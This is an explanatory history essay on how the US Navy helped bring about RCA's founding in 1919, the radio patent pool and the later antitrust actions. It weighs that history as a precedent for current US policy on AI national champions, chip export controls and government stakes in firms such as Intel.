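# The founding of RCA in 1919 as a precedent for state-backed AI companies

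## Why did the US Navy want an American radio company?

General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919 to run long-distance radio links between the United States and other countries. US Navy officers had pressed General Electric to keep that business out of British control, and RCA grew into one of the largest electronics and broadcasting firms of the twentieth century. It comes up today in arguments about national champions, which are companies that a government favours so that they will serve national aims, usually against foreign rivals. Reason's *How the Government Created RCA* treats it as a precedent for President Trump's efforts to bring the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under American ownership, and the same history is relevant to proposals for governments to back AI companies.

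### British cables

In 1919 a message could cross an ocean by undersea telegraph cable or by radio, and Britain dominated the cables. Hugh Aitken's *The Continuous Wave* (1985) gives the fullest account of why. British capital controlled most of the world's gutta-percha, the natural plastic that insulated the cables, and one British firm had a near-monopoly on making and laying them. British companies also owned most of the private network and had laid it to suit British trade and strategy, so many of the lines met in Britain or its colonies. Whoever held a relay point could read, delay or garble messages, or cut the line.

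Britain used that position within hours of entering the war in 1914, when it began cutting Germany's cables, including the two that ran from Emden through the English Channel to the Azores and Long Island. The British later spliced one of these onto a new section that ended in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Germany could no longer easily sell securities in New York, and it had to reach its diplomats through the radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, or by roundabout cable routes that the British could tap.

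British control of the cables also affected Americans, first as neutrals and then as allies. Newcomb Carlton, the head of the Western Union telegraph company, later told a Senate subcommittee that British naval intelligence collected the sacks of cable messages from his London offices every day and returned them the next morning. He had received assurances that nobody opened them. A naval attaché who had served in Rio de Janeiro gave the same senators specific cases of American merchants who complained that the British had delayed their messages or passed them to British businessmen. The British authorities denied it, and Aitken thinks conclusive proof was hard to find. But Walter Rogers, President Wilson's adviser on communications, pointed out that even if nobody read the messages, a firm gained an advantage just from knowing that two others were exchanging cables.

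Radio needed no relay point on British soil. General Pershing, who commanded the American army in France, insisted on a dependable radio link home in case the enemy cut the cables. No cable to Germany was working when the armistice was arranged in 1918, and the first contact was a radio call to Nauen.

### Marconi's terms

The Navy was troubled that a British company led the world's commercial radio trade. That company, British Marconi, had a subsidiary, American Marconi, that was the largest operator in the United States. The Navy had quarrelled with them from the start. According to the naval historian Howeth's *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (1963), American Marconi told the Navy in December 1899 that it would lease equipment but not sell it. The standard lease came with operators under Marconi's control and forbade them to exchange messages with any ship or station that used another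 maker's set. Shipowners who wanted to reach the most stations therefore had a strong reason to choose Marconi, and the company could hope for a monopoly without the expense of fighting rivals in court.

The Navy refused the lease and in 1903 fitted many of its ships with German equipment. Germany called an international conference that year. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) attributes this to Germany's refusal to accept a British monopoly. A second conference, in 1906, forced Marconi to accept messages from rival systems. The company began bidding for Navy contracts that year, but the ill feeling lasted. Around the start of the First World War, its American manager, Edward Nally, asked Lieutenant Stanford Hooper, a leading Navy radio officer, why it got so few government orders. Hooper replied that "there are a lot of things about your company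 we do not like" (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*).

Aitken attributes some of this to plain Anglophobia. The Navy disliked depending on foreigners, yet it bought large quantities of German apparatus. It also did much to cause this dependence. It spread its orders over many small American suppliers, so none grew strong, and it took little care over their patent rights. Its coastal stations handled ships' messages free of charge, which drew business away from private operators. In Germany, by contrast, the Kaiser ordered two rival groups in 1903 to merge into a single company, Telefunken, as a counterweight to Marconi. In 1918 the United States still had no private operating company that could compete with Marconi.

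### Spark, arc and alternator

It did have a better transmitter. The earliest radio sets made their waves with electric sparks. Each spark produced a burst that died away quickly, like the note of a struck bell, and this spread its energy over many frequencies. Spark stations therefore interfered with one another, and it was hard to tune a receiver to just one. A continuous wave stays at a steady strength, so nearly all its energy is at one frequency.

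Two American machines could produce continuous waves at high power. The Federal Telegraph Company of California built one of them, the arc transmitter, in which an electric arc burned steadily in a circuit that made the current oscillate. The Navy had equipped its long-distance stations with arc transmitters. They worked well, but they turned at most half the power they consumed into radio waves and gave off an unwanted second signal.

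General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, named after the engineer Ernst Alexanderson, was a generator similar in principle to those in a power station but built for far higher frequencies. A toothed steel rotor spins past fixed coils, and each tooth that passes a coil produces one cycle of current. The frequency is therefore the number of teeth multiplied by the number of turns per second. For example, 600 teeth at 37 turns per second give 22,200 cycles per second, compared with 50 or 60 for household current. Holding the rotor at a steady speed gives a very pure signal, and General Electric had an excellent speed regulator.

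In early 1917, General Electric installed a 50-kilowatt alternator at American Marconi's station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, which the Navy ran during the war. Aitken reports that it gave better transatlantic service than either the Navy's 100-kilowatt arc near Washington or the 350-kilowatt spark set that Marconi had installed at New Brunswick. For a time, the alternator carried almost all the radio traffic across the Atlantic, after winter storms had brought down the antennas of two other stations and the transmitter at a third had burnt out.

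A 200-kilowatt alternator joined the smaller one at New Brunswick in September 1918 and carried most of the radio traffic with Europe until February 1920. Merrill, in *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*, says it was installed in January 1918 and broadcast Wilson's Fourteen Points that month. Aitken's September date is safer because he worked from General Electric's own papers. He says the company didn't complete the machine until May, so any broadcast from New Brunswick in January would have come from the smaller alternator.

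By the armistice, American Marconi owned the New Brunswick station, General Electric owned its alternator transmitters, and the Navy operated both. The alternator was the best long-distance transmitter available in 1919, though vacuum tubes would make it obsolete within a few years. British Marconi, whose own stations still relied on spark transmitters, badly wanted it.

### A country full of partial patents

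Besides a good transmitter, a radio system needed many other inventions, whose patents belonged to different owners. Patent owners could stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention they owned. The worst case was the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified and detected signals. In September 1916 a court ruled that the inventor Lee de Forest's tube infringed a Marconi patent on an earlier two-element tube, and that Marconi was infringing de Forest's patent on the improved version. Neither side could then legally make the better tube without the other's consent, and anyone else needed the consent of both.

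Two patent owners can end such a deadlock with a cross-licence, an agreement to let each other use their patents. Several companies can form a patent pool, a set of cross-licences that lets all of them use one another's patents and exclude outsiders.

During the war the government dealt with the patent problem by taking on the legal risk itself. An act of 1910 let patent owners claim compensation from the United States if the government used their inventions without permission. Lower courts read this as protecting the Navy's suppliers as well, and manufacturers began to build sets to Navy designs regardless of whose inventions they contained. Then, on 4 March 1918, the Supreme Court held that the suppliers were liable, and they threatened to stop production. Later that month Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to the de Forest company accepting some of the responsibility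 on the government's behalf. An act of 1 July 1918 required patent owners to sue the United States, rather than the suppliers, over government work.

Both Merrill and Reason call this arrangement a moratorium on patents, which is a little misleading because the owners kept their claims and the government took over the liability. Howeth records that an official board later recommended awards of about $2.9 million, including nearly $1.3 million for American Marconi.

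The wartime protection from patent suits covered only government work, so companies lost the freedom to use one another's inventions when the war orders stopped. Lieutenant Commander Edwin Loftin, the Navy's patent specialist, said in 1919 that none of the companies making radio sets for the Navy held enough basic patents to supply a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing somebody else's. An American radio company would therefore need not only American owners but also somebody to bring the patent holders together.

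### Daniels tries to keep the stations

Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, wanted the Navy to own the whole radio system. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), written a week before the United States entered the war, he asked for power to operate every private station of military use and to close any that could interfere with the fleet. He also wanted to buy some stations and keep them in peacetime. When war came in April, Wilson ordered the takeover. Merrill counts 53 commercial stations that the Navy took over and 28 that it closed. Most of the rest belonged to American Marconi.

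Daniels then began buying radio stations and patents. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for Federal Telegraph's stations and arc patents, after hearing that British Marconi was about to acquire the patents. In November, after the armistice, it paid American Marconi $1.45 million for 45 coastal stations and the sets on 330 ships. Congress had authorised neither the November purchase nor the policy behind it, and Daniels later faced threats of impeachment. The main stations still in private ownership were American Marconi's long-distance ones, of which New Brunswick was the most important. The Navy would have to return them once the national emergency formally ended.

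Daniels, a southern Populist, believed on principle that the government should run radio as it ran the mails. He wrote in his diary in 1917 that "Communication is a governmental function". His advisers added the practical argument that stations would interfere with one another unless a single authority assigned the frequencies. A bill to give the Navy its monopoly went before a House committee in December 1918. Radio companies and amateurs fought it, the Republicans had just won control of the next Congress, and wartime government control of the telegraphs had won the idea little support. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to table the bill. Aitken thinks Daniels might have won something smaller, such as naval control of the coastal stations. Instead, Daniels wrote to the leaders of both houses in July to ask again for the whole monopoly, and failed again. According to White's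 *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, Congress also challenged the wartime purchases and told the Navy to return the stations. The Navy handed them over to private operators on 1 March 1920.

Several of Daniels's own officers had never shared his aim. Hooper saw no excuse for government ownership of the transoceanic business, though he agreed with the secretary that foreigners should not control it. By early 1919, Congress would not let the Navy keep the long-distance stations, and returning them to private ownership would mean giving them back to American Marconi. Hooper wanted an American company strong enough to take Marconi's place, and he could think of only two firms capable of doing so, General Electric and the telephone company AT&T.

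### How real was the British threat?

Aitken concludes, with good evidence, that American fears of a Marconi monopoly and of British imperialism "fed on each other" and that both were "if not baseless, at least exaggerated." The war had badly weakened the British economy. British Marconi had fallen behind in technology, and its only proprietary high-power transmitter was an improved spark set that most observers thought obsolete. The company was also not an arm of the British state, which gave the first two stations in its planned imperial radio chain to Cyril Elwell, a former Federal Telegraph engineer, who equipped them with arc transmitters. His work also showed that Britain could get continuous-wave transmitters without American permission, since the basic British patent on the arc had expired in 1914.

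The British saw even the cable monopoly differently. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, said that the only transatlantic cable Britain controlled was the one it had taken from Germany. American companies owned or leased the other thirteen.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Western Union was an American company, but it still let the Admiralty hold its messages overnight in a warehouse, because Carlton believed its British landing licence required this. American ownership therefore did little to protect messages on a cable that landed in Britain. The Navy's worry on this point rested on recent experience, even if the stories of stolen trade secrets remained unproven.

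The fear of a radio monopoly was less justified, though it was reasonable over a span of two or three years. Alexanderson estimated that the long wavelengths then in use had room for only about twelve first-class stations. A company that got its stations running first and signed agreements with partner stations abroad would be hard to dislodge. In the spring of 1919, the Marconi companies were offering to buy at least 24 alternators, enough to keep General Electric's factory busy into 1921. A lasting monopoly was unlikely, because it would have required a lasting technical lead, which nobody had. When Hooper toured British laboratories in 1920, he saw 10-kilowatt vacuum tubes that he judged "far ahead of anything in the United States."

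## What did the country get from RCA?

In 1919 Navy officers persuaded General Electric not to sell its alternators to the Marconi companies. General Electric then bought out American Marconi and put the business into a new company, RCA. This quickly achieved the Navy's first aim, to get foreign owners out of American radio. RCA took over American Marconi's business on 20 November 1919, and its articles limited foreigners to a fifth of the voting shares. On 1 March 1920, the day the Navy handed back the long-distance stations, RCA opened a commercial transatlantic service.

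Customers immediately got lower prices for transatlantic messages. The cable companies had charged 25 cents a word between New York and London for more than thirty years. Aitken reports that RCA opened at 17 cents, and that by April 1923 both RCA and the cable companies charged 20. RCA carried 7 million paid words in 1920 and 22.5 million in 1922. By 1923 it had about 30 percent of the transatlantic traffic, competing with about seventeen cables, and half the traffic across the Pacific, where there was only one cable. Most of the countries it served had never had a direct telegraph link with the United States. Schwoch concludes in *The American Radio Industry and Its Latin American Activities, 1900-1939* that by the 1920s radio had ended the old dependence on European cable systems.

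An American company, Western Union, hampered this service most. RCA had offices only in New York and Washington, so it relied on domestic telegraph companies to collect messages everywhere else. Western Union had a financial interest in the Atlantic cables and would not accept messages to Europe marked "via radio". It offered to handle RCA's traffic for 20 percent of RCA's gross overseas receipts, which Owen Young, the General Electric vice-president who chaired RCA, thought would take all the profit. In December 1920 RCA's German circuit carried 233,000 words into the United States and only 80,000 out. RCA got help in 1922 from Postal Telegraph, a much smaller company.

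### Independence or a shared cartel?

A radio station needs a partner at the other end, so RCA signed contracts, called traffic agreements, to exchange messages with foreign companies and governments. These usually included a swap of patent rights, and most made RCA the exclusive American partner. In the summer of 1920 the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, sent an executive to Europe to find partners for a competing service. RCA had already made its agreements, and he came home with none. Aitken calls the result "an international cartel". It kept out other American companies as well as protecting RCA from foreign competitors.

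RCA's hardest test was South America, where French and German companies already had concessions in Argentina and British Marconi was established in Brazil. In October 1921 RCA formed a consortium with all three. Young described the terms in a letter that Major General George Squier forwarded to the State Department. The four companies handed their South American rights to a board of trustees, which held them in equal shares. RCA named the chairman, a prominent American from outside the company, who could break a tie or veto any majority decision he thought unfair to the minority. Young claimed that the arrangement extended the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers from expanding in the Americas, to communications.

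RCA's veto only let it block the consortium's decisions, so the claim in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that the veto gave RCA control is too strong. The tie-break probably gave RCA more power. Each company named two trustees, so RCA needed just one ally to produce a tie, which the American chairman could settle. The United States had the strongest position in a shared cartel, while the South American countries had no seats on the board or on the committees that ran the stations.

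Lieutenant Commander Hooper, the officer who had pushed hardest for an American company, wanted American stations that were independent of the Europeans. Howeth says that he and Admiral Bullard, who represented the government at RCA's board meetings, approved the consortium. If so, Hooper soon changed his mind. Aitken quotes him warning in December 1921 that exclusive contracts would submerge each country's interests in an international pool. Two years later the acting secretary of the Navy told the State Department that the consortium was not "a bona fide American interest". Young answered with the narrower, practical point that the Europeans were already there and cooperation would get stations built, and he was right about that.

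### The patent pool

In the United States, RCA still could not supply a complete radio system. It had inherited Marconi's patent on the two-element vacuum tube, but AT&T held de Forest's patent on the three-element tube, so the old deadlock remained.

On 5 January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T, asking them to agree on some way to supply the market freely with tubes. Hooper drafted the letters and his acting chief signed them. The stated reason was safety at sea. Many merchant ships now had arc transmitters, whose steady waves produced only clicks and thumps in a simple crystal receiver, so a ship without tubes could miss another ship's distress call. Hooper later told Congress that the Navy had also grown uneasy about accepting liability for its suppliers' patent infringements and wanted to buy equipment without that risk.

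Aitken thinks the companies would "almost certainly" have acted without the Navy's letters. An executive at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, had proposed a joint radio company in May 1918, and General Electric's patent chief drew up principles for the negotiations on the day the letters went out. The Navy's request was still useful to the companies as political cover. AT&T quoted the letter at length in its press release announcing the deal.

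The agreement of 1 July 1920 covered far more than tubes. General Electric and AT&T cross-licensed their radio patents and extended the rights to RCA and Western Electric. They also divided the business between them. Roughly, General Electric and RCA got radio telegraphy, while AT&T got telephony by wire and most telephony by radio over land. AT&T paid $2.5 million for a stake in RCA. A plain exchange of licences, without dividing the business, would have met the Navy's request on tubes. Aitken reckons that lawyers could have drafted one in a couple of weeks.

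Westinghouse had meanwhile found a gap in RCA's patents, which did not cover the heterodyne receiver, and had bought into the company that owned it. The heterodyne lets an operator hear continuous-wave Morse by mixing the incoming signal with a second wave made inside the set, which produces an audible tone at the difference between the two frequencies. RCA had the best transmitter in the world but no legal right to use the best method of receiving its signals. In August 1920 Hooper strengthened Westinghouse's position by licensing the Navy's arc patents to Westinghouse's new subsidiary, in return for the Navy's right to use the heterodyne. He wanted a second supplier because General Electric had become the only firm able to bid for the Navy's radio orders. That autumn Westinghouse also bought Edwin Armstrong's patents on the feedback circuit, on which tube transmitters and most receivers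 depended.

But Westinghouse had no rights to the tubes, so it needed RCA's patents as much as RCA needed Westinghouse's. On 30 June 1921 Westinghouse joined RCA and received about a fifth of the shares. RCA, which had no factories, agreed to order 60 percent of its patented equipment from General Electric and 40 percent from Westinghouse, roughly in proportion to the size of their electrical businesses. Hooper had accepted the merger in principle, on condition that the two firms really competed for government orders and that Young officially consulted the government first. Young never did, and later explained that the others had signed while he was in Japan. Hooper wrote in a memorandum that Young was an excellent man but "we must take his word for nothing."

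RCA and its partners now controlled practically every important American patent in continuous-wave radio.

### Who could buy a vacuum tube?

The Navy had asked for the 1920 pooling agreement so that ships could get three-element tubes. For more than two years afterward, General Electric was the only company that could legally make the tubes for public sale, and RCA was the only one that could sell them. RCA used this position to refuse tubes to rival operating companies, and to shipowners unless they bought or leased its equipment or paid for its maintenance service.

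Hooper wrote to Young on 11 December 1920 that several people in RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment and were thwarting the manufacturers' efforts to serve the public. Young replied on 13 January 1921 that Hooper expected too much too soon, and asked for patience while he taught his staff to cooperate with the government. Four days later, according to Howeth's summary, Hooper complained that David Sarnoff, RCA's commercial manager, and others had gone back to "the same old Marconi idea" of a complete chain of coastal stations, and meant to pay for it with a monopoly of ships' equipment. Hooper thought RCA would do better to sell tubes to everyone and beat its rivals on quality. He also complained that RCA's staff had begun telling the Navy what equipment it should have.

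The comparison with Marconi was partly fair. Sarnoff and many of his colleagues had come from American Marconi, whose early leases had tied equipment to service in much the same way. Hooper himself had suggested that RCA take over Marconi's staff intact.

The Navy complained formally in April 1921, and RCA answered with veiled threats to sue commercial users who put its tubes in other makers' sets. RCA did not give way until April 1922, when its directors agreed to sell to shipowners and rival ship services, still with restrictions on use. That August it presented the change in its house magazine as a response to "the call of humanitarianism". In November the two-element patent expired, and de Forest, who had kept some rights to his invention, began selling tubes. In April 1923 RCA sued one of his customers, a rival ship-radio company.

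It is unclear how much harm the refusal did at sea. Most ships still used crystal receivers, which were adequate for spark signals, and Aitken notes that determined operators could buy semi-legal tubes at home or good ones in Japan. He gives no case of a ship lost because it lacked a tube. The episode is better evidence about the Navy's bargaining power. The Navy had helped bring the patent owners together without getting any promise about who would be allowed to buy.

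### The Navy loses its say

RCA also wanted to use the government's more than 140 radio patents. The Navy would license them to any American company that licensed its own patents in return. Westinghouse's subsidiary, a newcomer, had accepted those terms, but RCA refused. RCA therefore gave the Navy less access than the subsidiary did, even though the Navy had done more to promote RCA than any other company.

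By then Hooper was looking for a rival to RCA. In January 1921 Federal Telegraph, the Californian maker of arc transmitters, won a contract to build stations in China. The contract required Federal to own its patents, which it had sold to the Navy in 1918, and the Navy gave them back. Young proposed an international consortium for China like the one in South America. Hooper objected that Federal was the only possible competitor left in long-distance radio. The Navy's communications officers and Walter Rogers, by then an adviser to the State Department, also opposed Young's plan, because they wanted no foreign participation in the link between China and the United States. In a 1922 memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, Rogers warned that RCA would have a virtual monopoly in making long-distance transmitters if it absorbed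 Federal.

Federal could not raise the money, so in September 1922 it formed a joint company with RCA, which took 70 percent of the stock. Japanese opposition and Chinese delays still kept the stations from being built, and in 1927 RCA settled for relaying messages to Hong Kong through the Philippines. The Navy had backed Federal as a rival to RCA, but Federal was too weak to compete, and the Navy did not get a direct link to China.

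Part of the trouble was that Hooper wanted a single American company abroad, to face foreign monopolies, but several competing ones at home, to keep equipment cheap and good. These aims were hard to combine, and he had no means of enforcing either. Young complained that several departments were trying to make radio policy and that pleasing one often antagonised another. The Navy replied that President Theodore Roosevelt had put it in charge in 1904. RCA increasingly took its questions to Herbert Hoover's Department of Commerce instead. In June 1922 Hooper told Young that his disillusion was enough to make "a sad old man out of a patriotic, enthusiastic lad."

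### What nobody planned

The alternator, which the Navy had been so anxious to keep from Marconi in 1919, soon lost its value. General Electric built twenty of the 200-kilowatt model and even sold two to British Marconi, which installed them in Wales in 1921. In a trial in the autumn of 1922, RCA ran two of its transatlantic circuits on vacuum tubes instead of alternators for sixteen hours. The last two alternators went to Brazil in 1924 and were returned as scrap three years later.

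Short waves undermined the rest of the plan. Engineers had believed that only very long waves could cross an ocean, which was why Alexanderson saw room for just a dozen first-class stations. In December 1921 American amateurs sent short-wave signals across the Atlantic. Aitken says an amateur with a good receiver and a directional antenna could now do with one kilowatt what RCA and Marconi had been attempting with 200. The shortage of room for stations, which had made an early lead so valuable, was disappearing.

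Broadcasting changed RCA even more. Schwoch credits broadcasting mainly to amateurs and says the people who made radio policy had never really considered it. One amateur, the Westinghouse engineer Frank Conrad, played records over the air from his garage in Pittsburgh. Westinghouse saw a way to sell receivers and opened a station, KDKA, in the autumn of 1920. Sarnoff had been proposing a "radio music box" for the home since 1916, but in June 1920 RCA gave him only $2,000 for it, left over from a cancelled tube project.

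According to Howeth, Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not keep up, and it received only $11 million of the $60 million that the public spent on receivers in 1922. Some two hundred independent manufacturers took most of the rest, many of them infringing RCA's patents. Tubes were fairly easy to copy, and RCA was slow to follow changes in taste because two other companies designed and made its products.

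The 1920 agreement barely mentioned broadcasting, which was partly telephony and partly something new, so AT&T and the RCA group fought over who could make transmitters, sell receivers and charge for airtime. In 1924 an arbitrator's draft decision went against AT&T on almost every point. AT&T then obtained a legal opinion that the contract, as the arbitrator read it, broke the antitrust laws. The two sides settled in 1926. AT&T left broadcasting and sold its main station to RCA for $1 million, and RCA and its partners founded the National Broadcasting Company.

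### The antitrust actions

RCA's lawsuits and its pressure on dealers to stock its whole range made it unpopular, and in March 1923 the House of Representatives asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The commission's report printed RCA's contracts in full and found that it was very difficult, if not impossible, to work in the industry without RCA's licences. The commission filed a complaint in 1924 and dropped it in 1928. By then RCA had relaxed its policy, and from 1927 it licensed reputable manufacturers on terms that Howeth considers fair.

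In May 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, over both the shareholdings and the exclusive licences. RCA risked losing its station licences if it lost the case, because the Radio Act of 1927 denied them to any company that a court had found guilty of monopolising radio. The companies settled in November 1932. General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to sell all their RCA shares within three years, and the partners removed the exclusive terms from their cross-licences.

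RCA fared rather well in the breakup. It kept the use of its parents' patents and the radio factories they had transferred to it in 1930, and the parents cancelled about half of the $18 million it owed them. The government had spent more than two years dismantling a structure that another part of the government had encouraged. This left RCA an independent company that made its own products.

### Would radio have developed without RCA?

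Young told senators in 1929 that before the pool "nobody had patents enough to make a system." Howeth accepts that somebody had to bring the patents under control, but he accuses RCA of copying the old Marconi tactics and costing its shareholders and the public millions of dollars, mostly in lawyers' fees. Aitken is kinder, saying RCA had little to apologise for by the standards of 1919, although he sees no technical need for the exclusive terms. Both the defence and the accusation are right, because the same contracts ended the deadlock by sharing the patents and created the cartel by dividing up the markets. The 1932 settlement showed that the companies could share patents without dividing up markets.

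We can't know exactly what would have happened without RCA, but the evidence rules out some of the larger claims about what it achieved. The deadlock over the tube would have ended eventually, because General Electric and AT&T were already preparing to negotiate, and the expiry of the two-element patent in November 1922 would have removed AT&T's main obstacle. Broadcasting began outside RCA, although Westinghouse could not have legally sold tube receivers without access to the pooled patents.

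RCA was not the only possible American operator either. By August 1920 Westinghouse's subsidiary had rights to a proven arc transmitter and a better receiver than RCA's. It lacked foreign partners, chiefly because RCA had already signed them up. But Westinghouse had entered the business partly to match General Electric, so it might not have tried without RCA.

RCA may not deserve credit for the cheaper messages, because American Marconi might well have cut prices too. It owned the same stations, wanted the same alternators and would have competed with the same cables. But American Marconi's largest shareholder would still have been British.

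## Does the RCA case support state-backed AI companies?

People cite RCA on both sides of today's argument about how closely governments should work with companies. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists RCA among the precedents for the Trump administration's purchases of shares in private firms, and suggests RCA may be more relevant now than Lincoln's support for the railways. An article in Reason compares the buyout of American Marconi with Trump's pressure on TikTok's Chinese owner to sell, and expresses hope that this part of history won't repeat itself. Neither applies the case to frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models.

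### Did the government make companies pool their patents?

RCA was founded in October 1919, before the radio patents were pooled. General Electric and AT&T signed their cross-licence in July 1920, and Westinghouse joined in June 1921. CSIS is therefore wrong to say that RCA was made possible because the Navy and the Justice Department "required" Westinghouse, General Electric and Marconi to pool their patents. Marconi was never a partner in the pool, because RCA had already taken over Marconi's American company and its patents. CSIS also leaves out AT&T, which held the patent on the three-element tube.

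The Navy wrote letters asking General Electric and AT&T to come to terms, which they were already preparing to do, but it did not require them to. The nearest thing to compulsion was the wartime protection from patent suits, which covered only government work. The Justice Department's main intervention came in 1930, when it sued to break up the arrangement. Reason says the government "encouraged" the companies to cross-license, which is more accurate than saying it required them to.

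CSIS also cites RCA in a discussion of equity stakes, but the government never owned shares in RCA. The case is instead a precedent for officials encouraging private companies to reorganise an industry without first getting binding promises about tubes, patents or competition.

### What is Washington offering AI companies?

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim is to help them win business abroad against Chinese rivals, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news site Sina reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) that by 17 November the Commerce Department had chosen a first batch of 33 export packages, each put together by several companies. These packages seem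 to be the official version of the Journal's list.

They belong to the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. The Commerce Department says the program is meant to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. Each package combines hardware, data, models, security and applications for particular industries. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). American officials will offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a menu. The Commerce Department says the groups behind them get priority access to federal financing and may also get faster export licence reviews.

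A champion in this sense gets help with sales, which is separate from government ownership. CSIS counts about $10 billion of federal money committed in exchange for shares. Of that, $8.9 billion went to the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting a grant that Congress had already funded. The CSIS list included no AI developers.

Discussion of government stakes in AI developers grew in the summer of 2026. In June, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) described unfinished negotiations with OpenAI. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to state-owned US investment funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50 percent. R Street,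 a free-market think tank that opposes such stakes, cites reports that officials had also held preliminary talks with Anthropic. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that the two had not discussed one.

### Comparing the tools

| Aim | RCA | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technology from a foreign rival | Navy officers persuaded General Electric not to sell alternators to the Marconi companies | The Commerce Department can refuse export licences for advanced chips |
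| Remove a foreign owner | General Electric bought out American Marconi | A 2024 law threatened TikTok with a ban unless its Chinese owner sold it |
| Give the government a say in the company | Admiral Bullard could speak at board meetings but not vote | The government owns 9.9 percent of Intel without a board seat, and has a golden share in US Steel |
| Decide who may own the company | Foreigners could hold up to a fifth of RCA's voting shares | Nick Bostrom proposes opening AI companies to investors worldwide |
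| Win markets abroad | RCA signed mostly exclusive agreements with foreign operators | The government promotes export packages and helps to finance them |

Like the AI chip, the alternator was the best equipment of its day and a foreign rival wanted it, but the Navy needed to hold it back only for a short time. The blocked sale put General Electric in a strong position to buy American Marconi, and by 1921 General Electric was selling two alternators to British Marconi. Chip controls have to last much longer because they are meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

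At the same time, the government approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for* (2026), so they don't prove that any chips arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that all four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing. CSIS explains that the government takes a cut of the two chipmakers' revenue from China in return for permission to sell there. The Navy had no such financial interest in the alternators. A government that earns money from exports has a reason to approve them, and the RCA case doesn't show how to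 handle that conflict.

Reason's comparison with TikTok works well for the motive, since in both cases officials feared what a foreign company might do with a means of communication. The methods differed a good deal. Reason points out that Wilson never claimed the power to ban a platform on his own authority or asked for part of the sale price to go to the Treasury. The buyer also gained something different. General Electric combined American Marconi's stations with a transmitter that Marconi badly wanted and could not get elsewhere, so the purchase produced a stronger radio company, while a forced sale of TikTok mainly changes who controls an existing platform.

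Through Bullard's seat on RCA's board, the government could hear the company's plans and object to them, but it owned no shares. It owns shares in Intel but has no board seat, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Neither arrangement would have secured the vacuum tubes that Hooper wanted.

A golden share, which lets a government veto certain decisions, is much stronger. The Trump administration used the one in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street treats this as a warning about every government stake, and stretches the term "golden share" to cover ordinary minority holdings. That goes too far, because the Intel shares carry no comparable veto. R Street has a better argument in the case of Renault, which shows that a government can start as a passive shareholder and later decide to intervene. In 2015 the French government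 spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. The larger stake, together with a law that doubled the government's votes, let it defeat a proposal from Renault's board.

RCA's limit on foreign ownership has no close counterpart among current proposals for AI companies. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested instead that companies building the most powerful AI should be open to investors worldwide, so that people in other countries share in the gains and have less reason to fear or fight the project. RCA's founders wanted to keep foreign influence out, so their rule is a poor model if the aim is to persuade other countries to accept an American lead.

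### How radio and AI differ

The Navy's main worry in 1919 was that a British company owned the largest radio operator in the United States, and RCA's clearest success was removing that foreign owner. The United States doesn't have a foreign ownership problem in AI models. Its leading AI companies are already American, so the government doesn't need to create one or buy one back.

The United States does depend on a foreign supplier for advanced chips. CSIS says that Taiwan manufactures more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that American designers such as Nvidia rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their chips. Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips. This is the strongest modern parallel to the Navy's worries about cables and Marconi, but Intel starts from a much weaker position than General Electric did. General Electric already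 had the best transmitter in the world and needed stations, patents and foreign partners. Intel still trails TSMC, and CSIS accepts that money alone won't close the gap or persuade big customers to adopt Intel's newest chips.

There are also many champions now, and they compete with one another. RCA was the only American partner that most foreign operators would deal with, whereas a foreign buyer today can in principle choose between American suppliers, with 33 packages on offer. Whether that lasts will depend on the contracts. The packages are a convenience for the buyer if their members stay free to sell separately and to join rival groups. But if the members promise to deal only with one another, or a buyer grants one group exclusive rights in its country, the programme could reproduce the worst feature of the 1920 agreements.

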